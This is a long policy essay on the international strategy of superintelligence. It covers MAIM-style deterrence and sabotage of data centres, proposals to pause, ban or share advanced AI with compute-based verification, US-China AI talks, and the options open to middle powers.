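Hendrycks and Khoja think a red line doesn't have to be exact to deter rivals. American generals have hinted that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and nobody has tested the threat by taking down the power grid. Delaney adds that Russia doesn't know exactly what would make a NATO country shoot down one of its jets, and that this uncertainty restrains it.

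These examples show that a vague line can deter. But they involve events, such as a blackout or an aircraft crossing the border, that everyone would know about soon afterwards. Automation is gradual, and no single event marks the point where it has gone too far. No state has said whether the speed-up that METR estimates at Anthropic is already too much. A vague line may therefore discourage an open dash for superintelligence but do little to deter steady progress towards it.

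Drawing the line late also leaves rivals little time to act. MIRI warns that a recursion could go too quickly for anyone to identify it and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja cite projections that it would take months to years. But if automated research made a decade of progress in a year, the project would advance by the equivalent of two and a half years while a rival spent three months noticing, checking its evidence and deciding what to do.

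### Whether sabotage would stop anything

Sabotage has a mixed record even against delicate machinery. MIRI notes that the Stuxnet worm, the best-known cyberattack on Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. AI developers save copies of a model during training, so they can return to the last good copy if a run is sabotaged. In the strategy exercises MIRI describes, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed progress but never stopped it. The exercises are a small sample, and their results depend partly on what the organisers assumed.

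Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM can be useful without stopping a determined state. Escalating sabotage would make its project more expensive, push the state towards less dangerous methods and expose its intentions. If the state ignored every warning and moved its project behind heavy defences, others would have better grounds for drastic action.

Delay also helps some states more than others. The best Chinese models trail the American ones by months, so sabotage that delayed an American company by six months could remove most of its lead. The same delay would do almost nothing for Russia, which is much further behind. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that a country in Russia's position might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting a rival's project or stealing its models. The objection that sabotage only delays a project is therefore a limited problem for MAIM between close competitors,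 but a much bigger one if every nuclear power has to feel safe.

Even a close competitor would have to repeat the attack, and each attempt would teach the victim something about defending itself.

### Who would carry out the threat

The United States might retaliate for an attack on its data centres. Wildeford and Delaney point out that in 2018 the American government said it might use nuclear weapons after a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China might therefore prefer some risk of American domination to a serious risk of nuclear war. American leaders might also expect China to back down, since it has issued many "final warnings" without acting on them.

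MAIM's defenders think the ladder solves this problem, because a state that has carried out small attacks is easier to believe when it threatens a larger one. They also expect attitudes to change. Training a large model now seems legitimate and bombing the data centre does not, but people in 1930 would have found nuclear deterrence absurd. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr of RAND called threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja replied that sabotage was self-defence against an aggressive bid for total dominance.

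The American government is unlikely to see an attack on its own soil that way, whatever the philosophical arguments. Each side could sincerely believe it was defending itself, and wars have often started like that.

Another of their replies conflicts with the ladder. Critics had objected that a victim might not know who attacked it, and Hendrycks and Khoja answered that MAIM doesn't depend on this, because sabotage delays a project whoever carries it out. But they also want early attacks to warn the rival that it has crossed a line. An anonymous attack can't do that, because the victim might take it for an accident or a crime, or blame the wrong country. A state that reveals its role to send the warning can't also hide it to avoid retaliation.

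Delaney estimates a 70 percent chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If so, he gives a 60 percent chance that China will delay American AI by at least six months through attacks, and then a 60 percent chance that the United States will back down. Multiplied together, his estimates give about a 25 percent chance that all three will happen.

The same numbers give about a 17 percent chance that China will attack effectively and the United States won't back down (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4). Two-fifths of the serious attempts at sabotage would therefore end in the confrontation that MAIM is supposed to prevent. Delaney's percentages are personal judgements, but anyone who recommends MAIM needs some estimate of that fraction.

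### What a state gets for stopping

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr object that a state loses about as much by stopping as by being sabotaged, since it loses its programme either way. If it carries on, the sabotage might fail. A state that expects sabotage to succeed 80 percent of the time still sees a one-in-five chance of reaching superintelligence, so the threat alone gives it little reason to stop.

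Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a state would also have to pay for defences and face growing hostility, and they doubt that any government would continue under those conditions. Their argument holds only if these extra burdens are large. MIRI thinks that would require attacks on targets unrelated to AI, which would change the aim from blocking a project to punishing a country. Punishment is usually more likely than blocking to lead to a wider war.

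A state would have a better reason to stop if its rival stopped too. China could offer to limit its own projects if the United States did the same, and both would be safer than in a race. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that deterrence will lead to such agreements. But RAND's objection still applies to any version of MAIM that relies on threats alone. And if each side's restraint depends on the other's, both need some way to check that the other is complying.

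States also need to trust that restraint won't leave them open to attack. A nuclear state with missile submarines can wait, because it could still retaliate after a first strike. MAIM requires states to leave their AI projects exposed, so a state that thinks its rival will soon move its computers underground has a reason to strike before then. Hendrycks and Khoja want to discourage such hardening, but a government that fears sabotage will want to protect itself, and its rival may see that protection as the start of a bid for dominance.

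Proponents of mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) generally reply that conflict is unavoidable if states are rational and don't cooperate. MAIM is supposed to replace disorderly attacks with an orderly system of warnings. That could be better than an uncontrolled race, but a stable version of MAIM already requires much of the cooperation that the threats were supposed to produce.

### The attacks on data centres in the Gulf

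In 2026 Iran struck commercial data centres in the Gulf during its war with the United States and Israel. The strikes support one of MAIM's premises, because they show that data centres are vulnerable and that a state at war may target them. They may also have made attacking one seem less outlandish.

The strikes are weak evidence for the rest of the argument. Iran was already at war for other reasons, and the targets were ordinary commercial facilities, not superintelligence projects. No state had declared automated research off limits and then enforced that limit. The targets were also outside the territory of any nuclear power, so the strikes don't show that China would risk attacking a data centre in Texas.

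They fit better with Mueller's warning, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, that AI facilities could be attacked in wars that AI didn't cause. He gives the example of a war over Taiwan, in which either side might attack the other's AI industry to weaken its economy or pressure its leaders. Such an attack might also be mistaken for the start of a campaign to stop superintelligence.

### Other ways to prevent an attack

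Mueller thinks China may not want to sabotage American AI. It might be content to let the United States develop AGI first, steal what it needed and put the technology to better use. An attack would then interrupt the work it hoped to copy. Fearon, who doubts that AI will overcome nuclear deterrence, also sees little reason for a preventive attack. But leaders act on what they believe, so Mueller advises the country that is ahead not to exaggerate AGI's military benefits. He admits that companies looking for investors have a strong incentive to exaggerate them.

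*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends making the American AI industry resilient enough to survive attacks. This is nearly the reverse of MAIM, which depends on keeping that industry vulnerable. Spare capacity and backups threaten nobody directly, and a rival has less reason to attack if it expects to achieve little. But these measures don't protect anyone from what the leader might do with its project, so a rival that feared for its survival would still be afraid and might look for other targets.

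Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, would combine resilience with mutual restraint and assurances. But Mueller notes that a country can't both protect its projects as much as possible and reassure its rival by leaving them vulnerable. Better ways of identifying attackers look useful under almost any of these plans, since they would make anonymous sabotage less tempting and mistaken retaliation less likely.

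MIRI would keep the threat of force but set the limit much earlier, at producing advanced chips or acquiring enough of them to train a frontier model. Chip factories and large data centres take a long time to build, so rivals would have more time to notice and negotiate. States would have to give up many ordinary benefits of AI to stay within this limit, and the companies closest to superintelligence passed it years ago.

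## The advice to slow down, ban or share it by agreement

States could also hold back by agreement, using threats only as a last resort. Proposals for such an agreement differ considerably in what they would forbid, and their names don't reliably show how strict they are.

### Four kinds of agreement

Pacing, the mildest of these proposals, would delay new AI systems without ruling any out. "We Must Pace the Frontier", a September 2026 essay by Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, calls for outside evaluators inside the companies, industry coordination on how fast to move, and worldwide cooperation between governments. Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI and that Elon Musk posted "Dario is right", while ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta saw no need for an industry-wide slowdown. Altman and Amodei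 briefed the UN Security Council later that month. So far the companies have accepted the least demanding part of the proposal, since they can admit evaluators without slowing down.

A conditional halt stops work at the frontier until it is safe to go on. The most detailed version, which includes a draft treaty, is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI (2025). They want the United States and China to lead a coalition that prohibits large training runs and some AI research, possibly for decades. People could keep using today's models and building specialised AI, such as self-driving cars. The halt might end once alignment researchers had a record of solving problems over many years and a globally monitored project was ready to proceed cautiously. *An international treaty to implement a global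 compute cap* (2023) had already proposed a moratorium that borrowed from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons.

Some proposals would ban superintelligence itself. The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025, signed by tens of thousands of people, calls for a prohibition until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence can be built safely and the public strongly supports building it. In June 2026, Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, argued in the online magazine Persuasion that the United States should ban superintelligence at home and then seek an international agreement. The supporters he lists range from Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, to Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump.

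The Statement's "prohibition" forbids less than MIRI's "halt". The prohibition doesn't limit the size of a model, so a company could keep improving its systems until it believed the next one would be superintelligent. Scher and colleagues set their limit much earlier because developers can't reliably predict what their next model will be able to do.

The fourth kind of agreement is to build superintelligence together, or at least share what it produces. In *Multinational AGI Consortium* (2023), Jason Hausenloy, Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a single institution to develop advanced AI. Its members would share the benefits and ban the work everywhere else. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe and colleagues, 2020) suggests a looser form of sharing, in which the present companies stay in place but promise in advance to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits.

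### Why a state that wants superintelligence might still agree

A state that thinks superintelligence would be enormously valuable also has the most to lose from a failed attempt to build it. A halt only delays the benefits, although how much the state loses by waiting depends heavily on how much it discounts the future. During the halt, the state no longer has to fear that its rival will build superintelligence first, or that either of them will lose control of it.

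Sharing the benefits can make this bargain even better, because the second half of a huge fortune adds much less to people's lives than the first half. Suppose superintelligence would make the winner's citizens a hundred times richer, while an agreement would make both countries' citizens fifty times richer. On the scale Jones used for his gamble with extinction, wellbeing is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's. The agreement brings each country 6.98, and victory brings the winner 6.99. A government that cared only about its citizens' wellbeing should refuse to race if racing added more than a 1-in-700 chance of extinction. Even with log utility, which gives more weight to extra wealth, the limit would be only about 6.5 percent.

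Power is harder to share than medicines or profits, because half the world's military strength may be worth far less to a state than all of it, and no treaty can give two states dominance over each other. How much sharing helps therefore depends on why a state is racing. A reliable agreement gives most of what it wants to a state that mainly fears being dominated, but a share of the medicines and profits won't do much to dissuade a state that wants to dominate.

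Promises to share superintelligence are hard to trust, like the promises of rising states, because once one country has a working system, it could keep the benefits and the others might be unable to make it share. A joint laboratory could reduce this danger if its members divided control of the system so that none could run it alone. But their scientists would take home much of what they learned, which would help each member build its own superintelligence if the partnership broke down.

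The closest precedent is the Baruch Plan of 1946. The United States, then the only nuclear power, proposed that an international authority control all dangerous atomic work and that no country be able to veto punishment for cheating. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were in place, but the Soviet Union wanted them destroyed first. The talks failed, and the Soviets tested their own bomb in 1949. States negotiating over superintelligence would have one advantage, since neither side has it yet, but they would still have to settle who gives up a lead first.

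### What inspectors would count

An agreement between rivals needs some way to detect cheating. Scher and colleagues begin with limits on the computation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. They would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. The upper limit is low by present standards. DeepSeek used about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train R1, and OpenAI used about 5 × 10²⁴ for its open-weight model gpt-oss-120B.

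The treaty counts chips because foreign inspectors can't observe the calculations run on them. Outside monitored sites, nobody could keep more computing power than that of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. An H100 does roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at half its top speed for low-precision arithmetic. At that rate, 16 of them would reach 10²² FLOP in about a week but take about two years to reach 10²⁴.

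Bigger training runs are harder to hide. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP that finished in a month would need nearly 40,000 H100s, along with buildings to house them and electricity to power them. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP in the same time would need only about 400, which would cost some $12.5 million. The treaty would therefore work well for detecting attempts to push far beyond today's largest models, but much less well for detecting small breaches of the limit.

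Scher and colleagues would check compliance in four steps.

1. Find the chips that already exist. Police and intelligence agencies would use sales records, compulsory reports, electricity consumption, whistleblowers and surprise inspections.
2. Follow new chips from the factory. Very few companies can make the best ones, or the machines that print them, so there are few places to watch.
3. Check what the chips are doing. Inspectors would at first have constant access to data centres, so that they could tell whether the chips were training new models or only running old ones.
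4. Check what researchers are doing. Perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people could contribute to the forbidden research, and governments could interview them.

In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to make the third step less intrusive. Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model it was working on, which inspectors could retrieve later. The developer would keep records of every training run and use them to prove that the snapshots came from permitted work. Inspectors could then examine a random sample of chips instead of watching them all.

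Suppose a country has registered a million chips. If it secretly used 40,000 of them for a forbidden run, inspectors who checked 74 chips at random would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one that was used. If the run used 400 chips, they would have to check about 7,500 for the same chance. Neither number of checks is unreasonable for a treaty this important.

But sampling can't find chips that are missing from the register, and registering only new chips wouldn't solve this. Scher and colleagues point out that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the world's total. American export controls show how hard it is to keep track of chips. By late 2026, Chinese companies were using data centres in South-East Asia to rent advanced American chips they couldn't legally buy, and Washington had to write new rules to stop them. An inspector who counted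 only the chips inside China would have missed the rented ones.

Miotti has more confidence in satellites. He notes that the Federation of American Scientists used free images to follow the construction of a large data centre in the United Arab Emirates. Such images help locate data centres, but they can't show what the chips inside are doing.

Researchers who have assessed verification tend to think that it is possible but not ready. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent methods that states could eventually use to check each other, including security features built into chips, monitoring devices attached to them and programmes for whistleblowers. They say that much of the technology still needs development. Scher and colleagues describe remote checks on chips as at an early stage, and warn that an owner could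 defeat some of them by not updating a chip's software. Their treaty therefore begins with inspectors in the data centre, although governments would like that arrangement least.

### What better algorithms do to a limit

Any limit on computation gets weaker with time because researchers keep finding more efficient ways to train models. The computation needed to reach a given level of ability has recently fallen by about a factor of three each year. The table shows what would happen to the treaty's limits if this continued.

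| Years after the limit takes effect | A run of 10²⁴ FLOP matches a present-day run of | H100s needed to do what 16 do today |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 × 10²⁴ | 16 |
| 1 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 5.3 |
| 2 | 9 × 10²⁴ | 1.8 |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 0.6 |
| 5 | 2.4 × 10²⁶ | 0.07 |

After just over four years, a training run too small to need reporting would produce a model as capable as the largest the treaty allows today. Governments could lower the limits every year to keep up, but by the third year they would be regulating single chips, and eventually home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt this could work and think it would be wrong to try.

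Their alternative is to ban the research that makes training more efficient, which they admit is normally a bad idea. If a ban cut the yearly improvement from a factor of three to a factor of 1.2, those four years would become about 25. But some advances come in large jumps. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the computation required by a factor of about seven on its own, or nearly two years of ordinary progress. A similar discovery during a halt could undermine the limits with little warning, and so could a different kind of AI that needed few chips.

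The proposal is also becoming outdated. The November 2025 text described it as technically sufficient if states adopted it at once. It also said that if anybody trained a model able to do much of AI research, governments would have to control how people run models as well as how they train them, which would be far more intrusive. A year later, OpenAI's agents can do some of this research but are far from automating all of it. Even so, a government that negotiated from the 2025 text today would probably need to add some of those extra controls.

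### Cheats, outsiders and the people in charge

A state might hide a project or leave the agreement. Scher and colleagues doubt that any government has a large secret AI facility now, but they warn that this may change as governments recognise how much superintelligence could matter to their power. Leaving is harder to prevent, because the treaty lets states keep their chips, so a country that left could start a large training run almost immediately. If the members destroyed their chips and the factories that make them, a state that broke the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild, but everybody would lose the AI they already use. Scher and colleagues chose to keep the chips and rely on sanctions, with sabotage as a last resort. This brings back many of the difficulties with MAIM, though the threshold for acting would be clearer, because inspectors can measure a training run more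 easily than they can decide when AI has taken over research.

Aschenbrenner objected to treaties because an intelligence explosion would let a state that cheated win before others could respond. A halt avoids this problem only if it begins before models can automate AI research. Until then, a state that cheats has to make progress at something like the ordinary speed, which gives the others time to respond. This argument for a halt becomes less convincing with each year that passes without an agreement.

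Countries that never sign are less of a problem at first. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too, the next developer would probably need a couple of years. The two countries could use that time to bring others in, offering access to AI to those that join and imposing export controls on those that refuse. This would be awkward for middle powers, which might have to accept limits they had no part in writing.

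The objection that a halt would sacrifice AI's benefits is harder to answer, because its strength depends on how likely disaster is. Scher and colleagues concede that their plan would give up useful AI, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and end America's lead. They think a 10 percent chance of extinction justifies these losses. Someone who put the chance at one in a thousand, and expected superintelligence to cure cancer, could reasonably consider a decades-long halt a disaster.

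A shorter pause might be a compromise. A few years could be enough if AI can help work out how to control more advanced AI, as some researchers hope. Scher and colleagues reply that any AI safe enough to use might be too weak to solve that problem. They also accept that a five-year pause could reduce the risk substantially, so their argument supports preparing for a long halt more than committing to one now. A treaty that expired after five years unless its members renewed it would allow either a short halt or a long one. However, members would know the expiry date in advance, and a state that expected the others to start racing then would want to be ready.

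The MIRI treaty would put an executive council in charge of enforcement, initially made up of the United States and China, and would allow governments to monitor data centres and keep track of researchers. MIRI acknowledges that a government could abuse these powers, but replies that without an agreement, between one and ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. This is persuasive if superintelligence is close. If it is fifty years away, the surveillance would begin long before the danger existed. A joint laboratory would raise the stakes further, because one institution would end up holding the most powerful technology in the world, with no competitor able to check it.

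### What Washington and Beijing have agreed to

The United States and China, the two governments that matter most, are talking about AI, but about much smaller things than an agreement to slow down, ban or share superintelligence. Their first official talks on AI, in Geneva in 2024, achieved little. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) explains that the Americans sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese sent diplomats who wanted Washington to lift its export controls. It advises against trading chips for promises about safety, and considers a grand bargain to end the competition neither realistic nor desirable.

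Talks resumed in September 2026 as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the talks. When Xi Jinping visited Washington later that month, he and Trump agreed to continue the dialogue in November and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's sense of the term, which covers ordinary AI.

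The agenda was modest. Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping people in command of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). 玉渊谭天, a social media account close to China's state broadcaster, cited people involved in the negotiations in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. It suggested agreeing on what counts as a serious risk, then on which incidents to report and how quickly. These are sensible places to start. If an AI agent from one country accidentally broke into the other's power grid, a hotline could stop the victim from treating it as an attack, though it would not slow either country's AI development.

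Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would check this. Trump told NBC that both leaders wanted at least minimal safeguards. When asked what those might be, he said they hadn't gone into definitions, according to Realitatea's *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*.

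It isn't clear whether the dialogue promised for November took place. The Taiwanese news site UDN reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that both sides had confirmed it for 27 November. An Associated Press article of 1 December, published by WPXI as *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms*, describes the latest quarrels between the two governments but doesn't mention a meeting on AI. The two presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

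Few specialists expect these talks to lead to anything like the MIRI treaty soon. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. In the Caixin column *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri proposed a narrower topic for the next talks, what developers must do before they release a system. Governments could make progress on that without counting chips.

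The United States and China trust each other least over chips. *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) reported that a new American rule further restricting China's access to advanced chips took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. A treaty based on counting chips would require China to tell the United States where all its chips are. Chinese leaders might suspect that the list would be more useful for further export controls, or for choosing targets, than for preventing superintelligence.

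## Options for states that cannot build it themselves

Most governments can't build superintelligence, and the United States and China would probably write most of any treaty about it. Other governments can still decide what to make, what to buy, whom to side with and what to ask for in return. Winter-Levy and his co-authors at Carnegie think the right choice depends mainly on how fast the frontier advances and how large the frontier premium is. Combining these two factors gives four possible scenarios.

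| | Small frontier premium | Large frontier premium |
|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | Adopt for Advantage | Tiered Access |
| Fast progress | Transform or Die | Chokepoint World |

### What each world would reward

In Adopt for Advantage, AI resembles the personal computer. Good systems are cheap, they improve at a manageable pace, and no supplier can shut anyone out for long. A government does best by helping its companies and hospitals use AI well, and would waste money building its own systems.

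In Transform or Die, the systems are equally cheap, but they improve so quickly that a country can fall behind just by adopting them slowly. A health ministry that takes four years to buy software will always be using something obsolete. The government would need to secure enough electricity and data centres to run the models, speed up purchasing, and help people whose jobs disappear.

In the Tiered Access scenario, the best systems are much more useful than the alternatives, so their owners can decide who gets which version. Progress is slow, however, which leaves time to bargain. A country would want long contracts and security good enough for a supplier to trust it. The "trusted partners" scheme that G7 leaders discussed in June 2026 would suit this scenario.

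Chokepoint World, where Washington can restrict systems that nobody else can match, is the most dangerous for outsiders. Winter-Levy and his co-authors advise some middle powers to make themselves hard to replace in the frontier supply chain, or to find another way to make Washington depend on them, so that it would be reluctant to cut them off.

Late 2026 looks closest to Transform or Die, since progress is fast and open-weight models trail the leaders by only a few months. But the premium could grow even if that lag stayed the same. If the length of tasks AI can do doubles every four months, a model four months behind can do tasks half as long as the leader's. If it doubles every month, a model four months behind can do tasks only a sixteenth as long. Faster progress could therefore turn Transform or Die into Chokepoint World even if no one tightened restrictions.

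Governments don't know which future they will face, so the Carnegie paper looks for policies that would help in several. It argues that a supply-chain chokepoint would be valuable in almost all of them. It also warns against waiting for certainty, citing Taiwan, which invested in semiconductors in the early 1980s, and China, which built infrastructure for electric cars in the 2010s. Both investments paid off, but equally bold ones by other governments didn't. Japan spent roughly $400 million from 1982 on its Fifth Generation project, which was meant to make it the leader in AI but produced specialised computers that hardly anyone wanted.

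### Building a frontier model together

*The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026), published a few days after Washington cut off foreign access to Fable 5, sets out what it would take for middle powers to build their own frontier model. The plan assumes that the best systems give their owners a decisive economic and military lead, and that the United States is too unreliable to depend on. If both are true, a country without its own frontier system is at the mercy of those who have one. Leicht, a fellow at Carnegie, has long doubted these premises but thinks the evidence for them is growing.

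No single country could pay for the project or withstand American pressure alone. Leicht would start with the European Union, Canada and Australia, and invite Britain, Japan and South Korea to join later, because he thinks those three are likely to prefer their own arrangements with Washington. He told 80,000 Hours that the project might cost about $500 billion over four years and need about three million of Nvidia's recent Blackwell chips. Every six months of delay would add about $100 billion, so two years of negotiation would raise the total to about $900 billion.

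Spread over four years, the original $500 billion is about half of 1 percent of the three founding members' yearly output. They could afford it, but their treasuries would be borrowing for a product with no obvious customers. The United States could also offer one member a generous deal to leave. Leicht wants members to hand over most of their money, staff and computing sites at the start, so that leaving later would gain them little.

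A more basic problem is that the plan depends on American chips, and at first on American coding agents, to escape dependence on America. Leicht's answer is for the coalition to threaten to withhold Dutch chipmaking machines or South Korean memory. But a threat strong enough to obtain three million chips may also be strong enough to obtain access to American models, which would be far cheaper than building a rival. The best reply is that the coalition may lose this leverage, and a working model of its own would still be useful afterwards.

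Leicht doubts that governments will do it. The blogger guywj, in *The Future's Not Set*, praises the essay but worries that it could become an argument for doing nothing, since it dismisses anything smaller as pretence. A smaller model can be worth having as a fallback, or for secret government work and neglected languages. South Korea is trying this with competing teams of its own companies. According to its science ministry, the country produced eight notable models in 2025, compared with 59 from the United States and 35 from China. France has Mistral, but *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) puts European companies 6 to 12 months behind the frontier. Free open-weight models are closer to the frontier than that, so a national model adds security mainly if its makers could keep improving it after foreign developers stopped publishing theirs.

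### Owning something the leaders need

A state with a chokepoint can offer something scarce in return for access to AI, and threaten to withhold it if that access ends. The clearest example is the Netherlands, where ASML is the only company that makes the machines for printing the most advanced chips. Taiwan has the largest contract chipmaker, and South Korean companies make most of the fast memory that AI processors need.

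The advice works only if the leader can't find a substitute in time. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) recommends auditing supply chains, concentrating investment on one or two specialities, and giving governments the power to block foreign takeovers. Britain let Google buy the AI company DeepMind in 2014 for more than $500 million. Many people saw the sale at the time as a vote of confidence in British AI, but Chatham House now calls it a major strategic loss. DeepMind might not have got as far without Google's money and computers. Chatham House also admits that nobody knows which companies will be the ASMLs of the 2030s.

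A chokepoint takes effect slowly, whereas Washington switched off Fable 5 for the whole world within hours. If the Dutch government stopped exporting new chipmaking machines, American companies would keep the chips they have, and factories would go on printing more with the machines already installed. Refusing to repair those machines or stopping shipments of memory would take effect sooner, but existing data centres could still run for years, which might be long enough for an American project to finish. This is one way a follower's leverage decays, as it does in RAND's model of economic advantage.

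The United States could also retaliate. ASML's machines contain American technology, and Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) points out that American export rules already reach some equipment made abroad. Brookings therefore advises Europe, Japan and South Korea not to use their positions to apply pressure, and hopes that mutual dependence will restrain everyone without threats. This seems right while relations are tolerable, but dependence gives Washington no reason to hold back if its suppliers would never cut it off.

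Countries without a company like ASML can use weaker versions of the same strategy. Chatham House thinks energy could plausibly be the main limit on AI by 2030, which would help the Gulf states, with their cheap fuel, and cold countries such as Canada, Sweden and Finland, where data centres need less cooling. But many countries can sell electricity, so a buyer can usually go elsewhere. Leicht also sees opportunities in downstream industries. A cancer drug designed by AI still has to be tested and manufactured, and he told 80,000 Hours that American laboratories want to partner with established industries to get their data and financing.

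### Using it faster than others

A country might gain more from using AI well than from inventing it. Wired-Gov's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* (2026) argues that near-frontier models are good enough for the overwhelming majority of uses, including manufacturing, healthcare and shipping. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Race Worth Winning* adds that middle powers have working economies and bureaucracies to transform, and needn't spend their money on a race they were bound to lose. Japan is well placed to try this because it has a robotics industry, a shrinking workforce and a population comfortable with AI. Chatham House describes recent Japanese partnerships with Nvidia as a way to speed up adoption.

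If several AI companies compete on price, most of the profit might stay with the adopters, as with Davidson's German factories. But fast adoption also shifts power between buyer and seller, sometimes towards the seller. Forethought argues that the more middle powers use frontier AI, the more an AI company would lose by cutting them off. But suppose a country pays $10 billion a year for AI that saves it $50 billion. If the supply stops, the company loses $10 billion in sales, while the country loses $40 billion in net savings, plus the cost of restarting work it no longer has people to do. The company may also have no choice about whether to cut off supply, as Anthropic found in June.

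In *A Roadmap For AI Middle Powers*, Leicht thinks that commercial incentives are enough while AI remains mostly civilian, but that countries will need strategic leverage as it becomes a matter of security. A cheaper precaution is to stay able to switch suppliers. Chatham House calls this hedging and cites Japan and Singapore as countries with the skill to do it. They could require government systems to work with several suppliers' models and arrange replacements in advance. This costs more than using one supplier, and it fails if every good model comes from the same country.

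### Acting as a coalition

Brookings proposes that Europe, Japan and South Korea pool what needs scale, such as large training runs and computing sites, while each country controls how it uses the results. It calls this "modular sovereignty". The countries would still buy American processors and adapt Chinese open-weight models where that was safe.

The coalition would concentrate on machines in hospitals, power grids, railways, ports and defence, where buyers care who controls a system as well as what it costs. It could not compete on price, because China accounted for 54 percent of the world's new industrial robots in 2024. Brookings suggests starting with Noetra, a Japanese venture that is developing models for robotics with the backing of 44 companies and organisations. Noetra plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia processors, so even this project would depend on American export licences.

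The plan would raise money through public purchasing. Brookings estimates that the coalition would need several hundred billion dollars, but that existing European and national funds could plausibly provide only tens of billions. Public authorities in the EU buy about €2 trillion of goods and services a year. If they committed 1 percent of that to AI from within the coalition, its companies would have €20 billion a year in guaranteed sales and could borrow against those contracts. The drawbacks are that a hospital paying a fifth more for a trusted system would have less to spend on nurses, and that guaranteed sales give suppliers less reason to improve.

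Europe has tried this kind of cooperation before, with mixed results. Airbus succeeded because one company had the money, the responsibility and binding orders from launch customers. Gaia-X, an attempt at a European cloud, spent years on standards and never produced a competitor to the American companies. Liu (2026) prefers partnerships built on complementary strengths, in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*. Hindustan Times' *Digital swing states* suggests a partnership between India, France and Japan, which could threaten to switch to open-weight models if Washington restricted their access to American ones. The threat would be believable only while frontier models offered little advantage over open-weight models.

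Washington might not tolerate even a modest coalition. The EU, Japan and South Korea have signed Pax Silica, an American-led agreement on supply chains for chips, minerals and AI. In August 2026 Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter that would bar members from also belonging to "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with American ones. The draft doesn't name China, though a new Chinese-led AI organisation is the obvious target, and Brookings fears that the wording could also cover an independent effort by allies. Reuters couldn't establish whether the letter would be sent.

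Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, called on middle powers to unite in a speech at Davos in January 2026. Nine months later, Hindustan Times' *How to survive a predatory world order* judged the response patchy, partly because Brazil, India and South Africa weren't sure why Canada should lead them. The article cites Greenland as an example of successful resistance. When President Trump threatened to take the island, European governments stood by Denmark and prepared trade measures, financial markets reacted badly, and he settled for a security pact. In The Straits Times' *The trouble with the middle powers project* (2026), Gideon Rachman argues that smaller nations are already dangerously dependent and that American and Chinese dominance of AI will make this worse.

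### Pressing the great powers to stop

A state that can't build superintelligence, and doesn't trust whoever can, may want nobody to build it. In *The Awareness Gap*, Leicht expects states with little to offer an AI-driven economy to be tempted to slow AI down. They could refuse to host data centres, withhold equipment or campaign for a treaty.

This option assumes that the superpowers could, with some encouragement, come to fear superintelligence enough to stop pursuing it. Small states have helped to start a treaty before. Ireland proposed limits on the spread of nuclear weapons at the United Nations in 1958, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature ten years later. But that treaty suited the existing nuclear powers because it let them keep their bombs. In 2017, more than a hundred non-nuclear states backed a treaty banning nuclear weapons, and no nuclear power has joined it.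 A halt to superintelligence is more like the 2017 treaty, with the important difference that neither superpower would be giving up something it already has.

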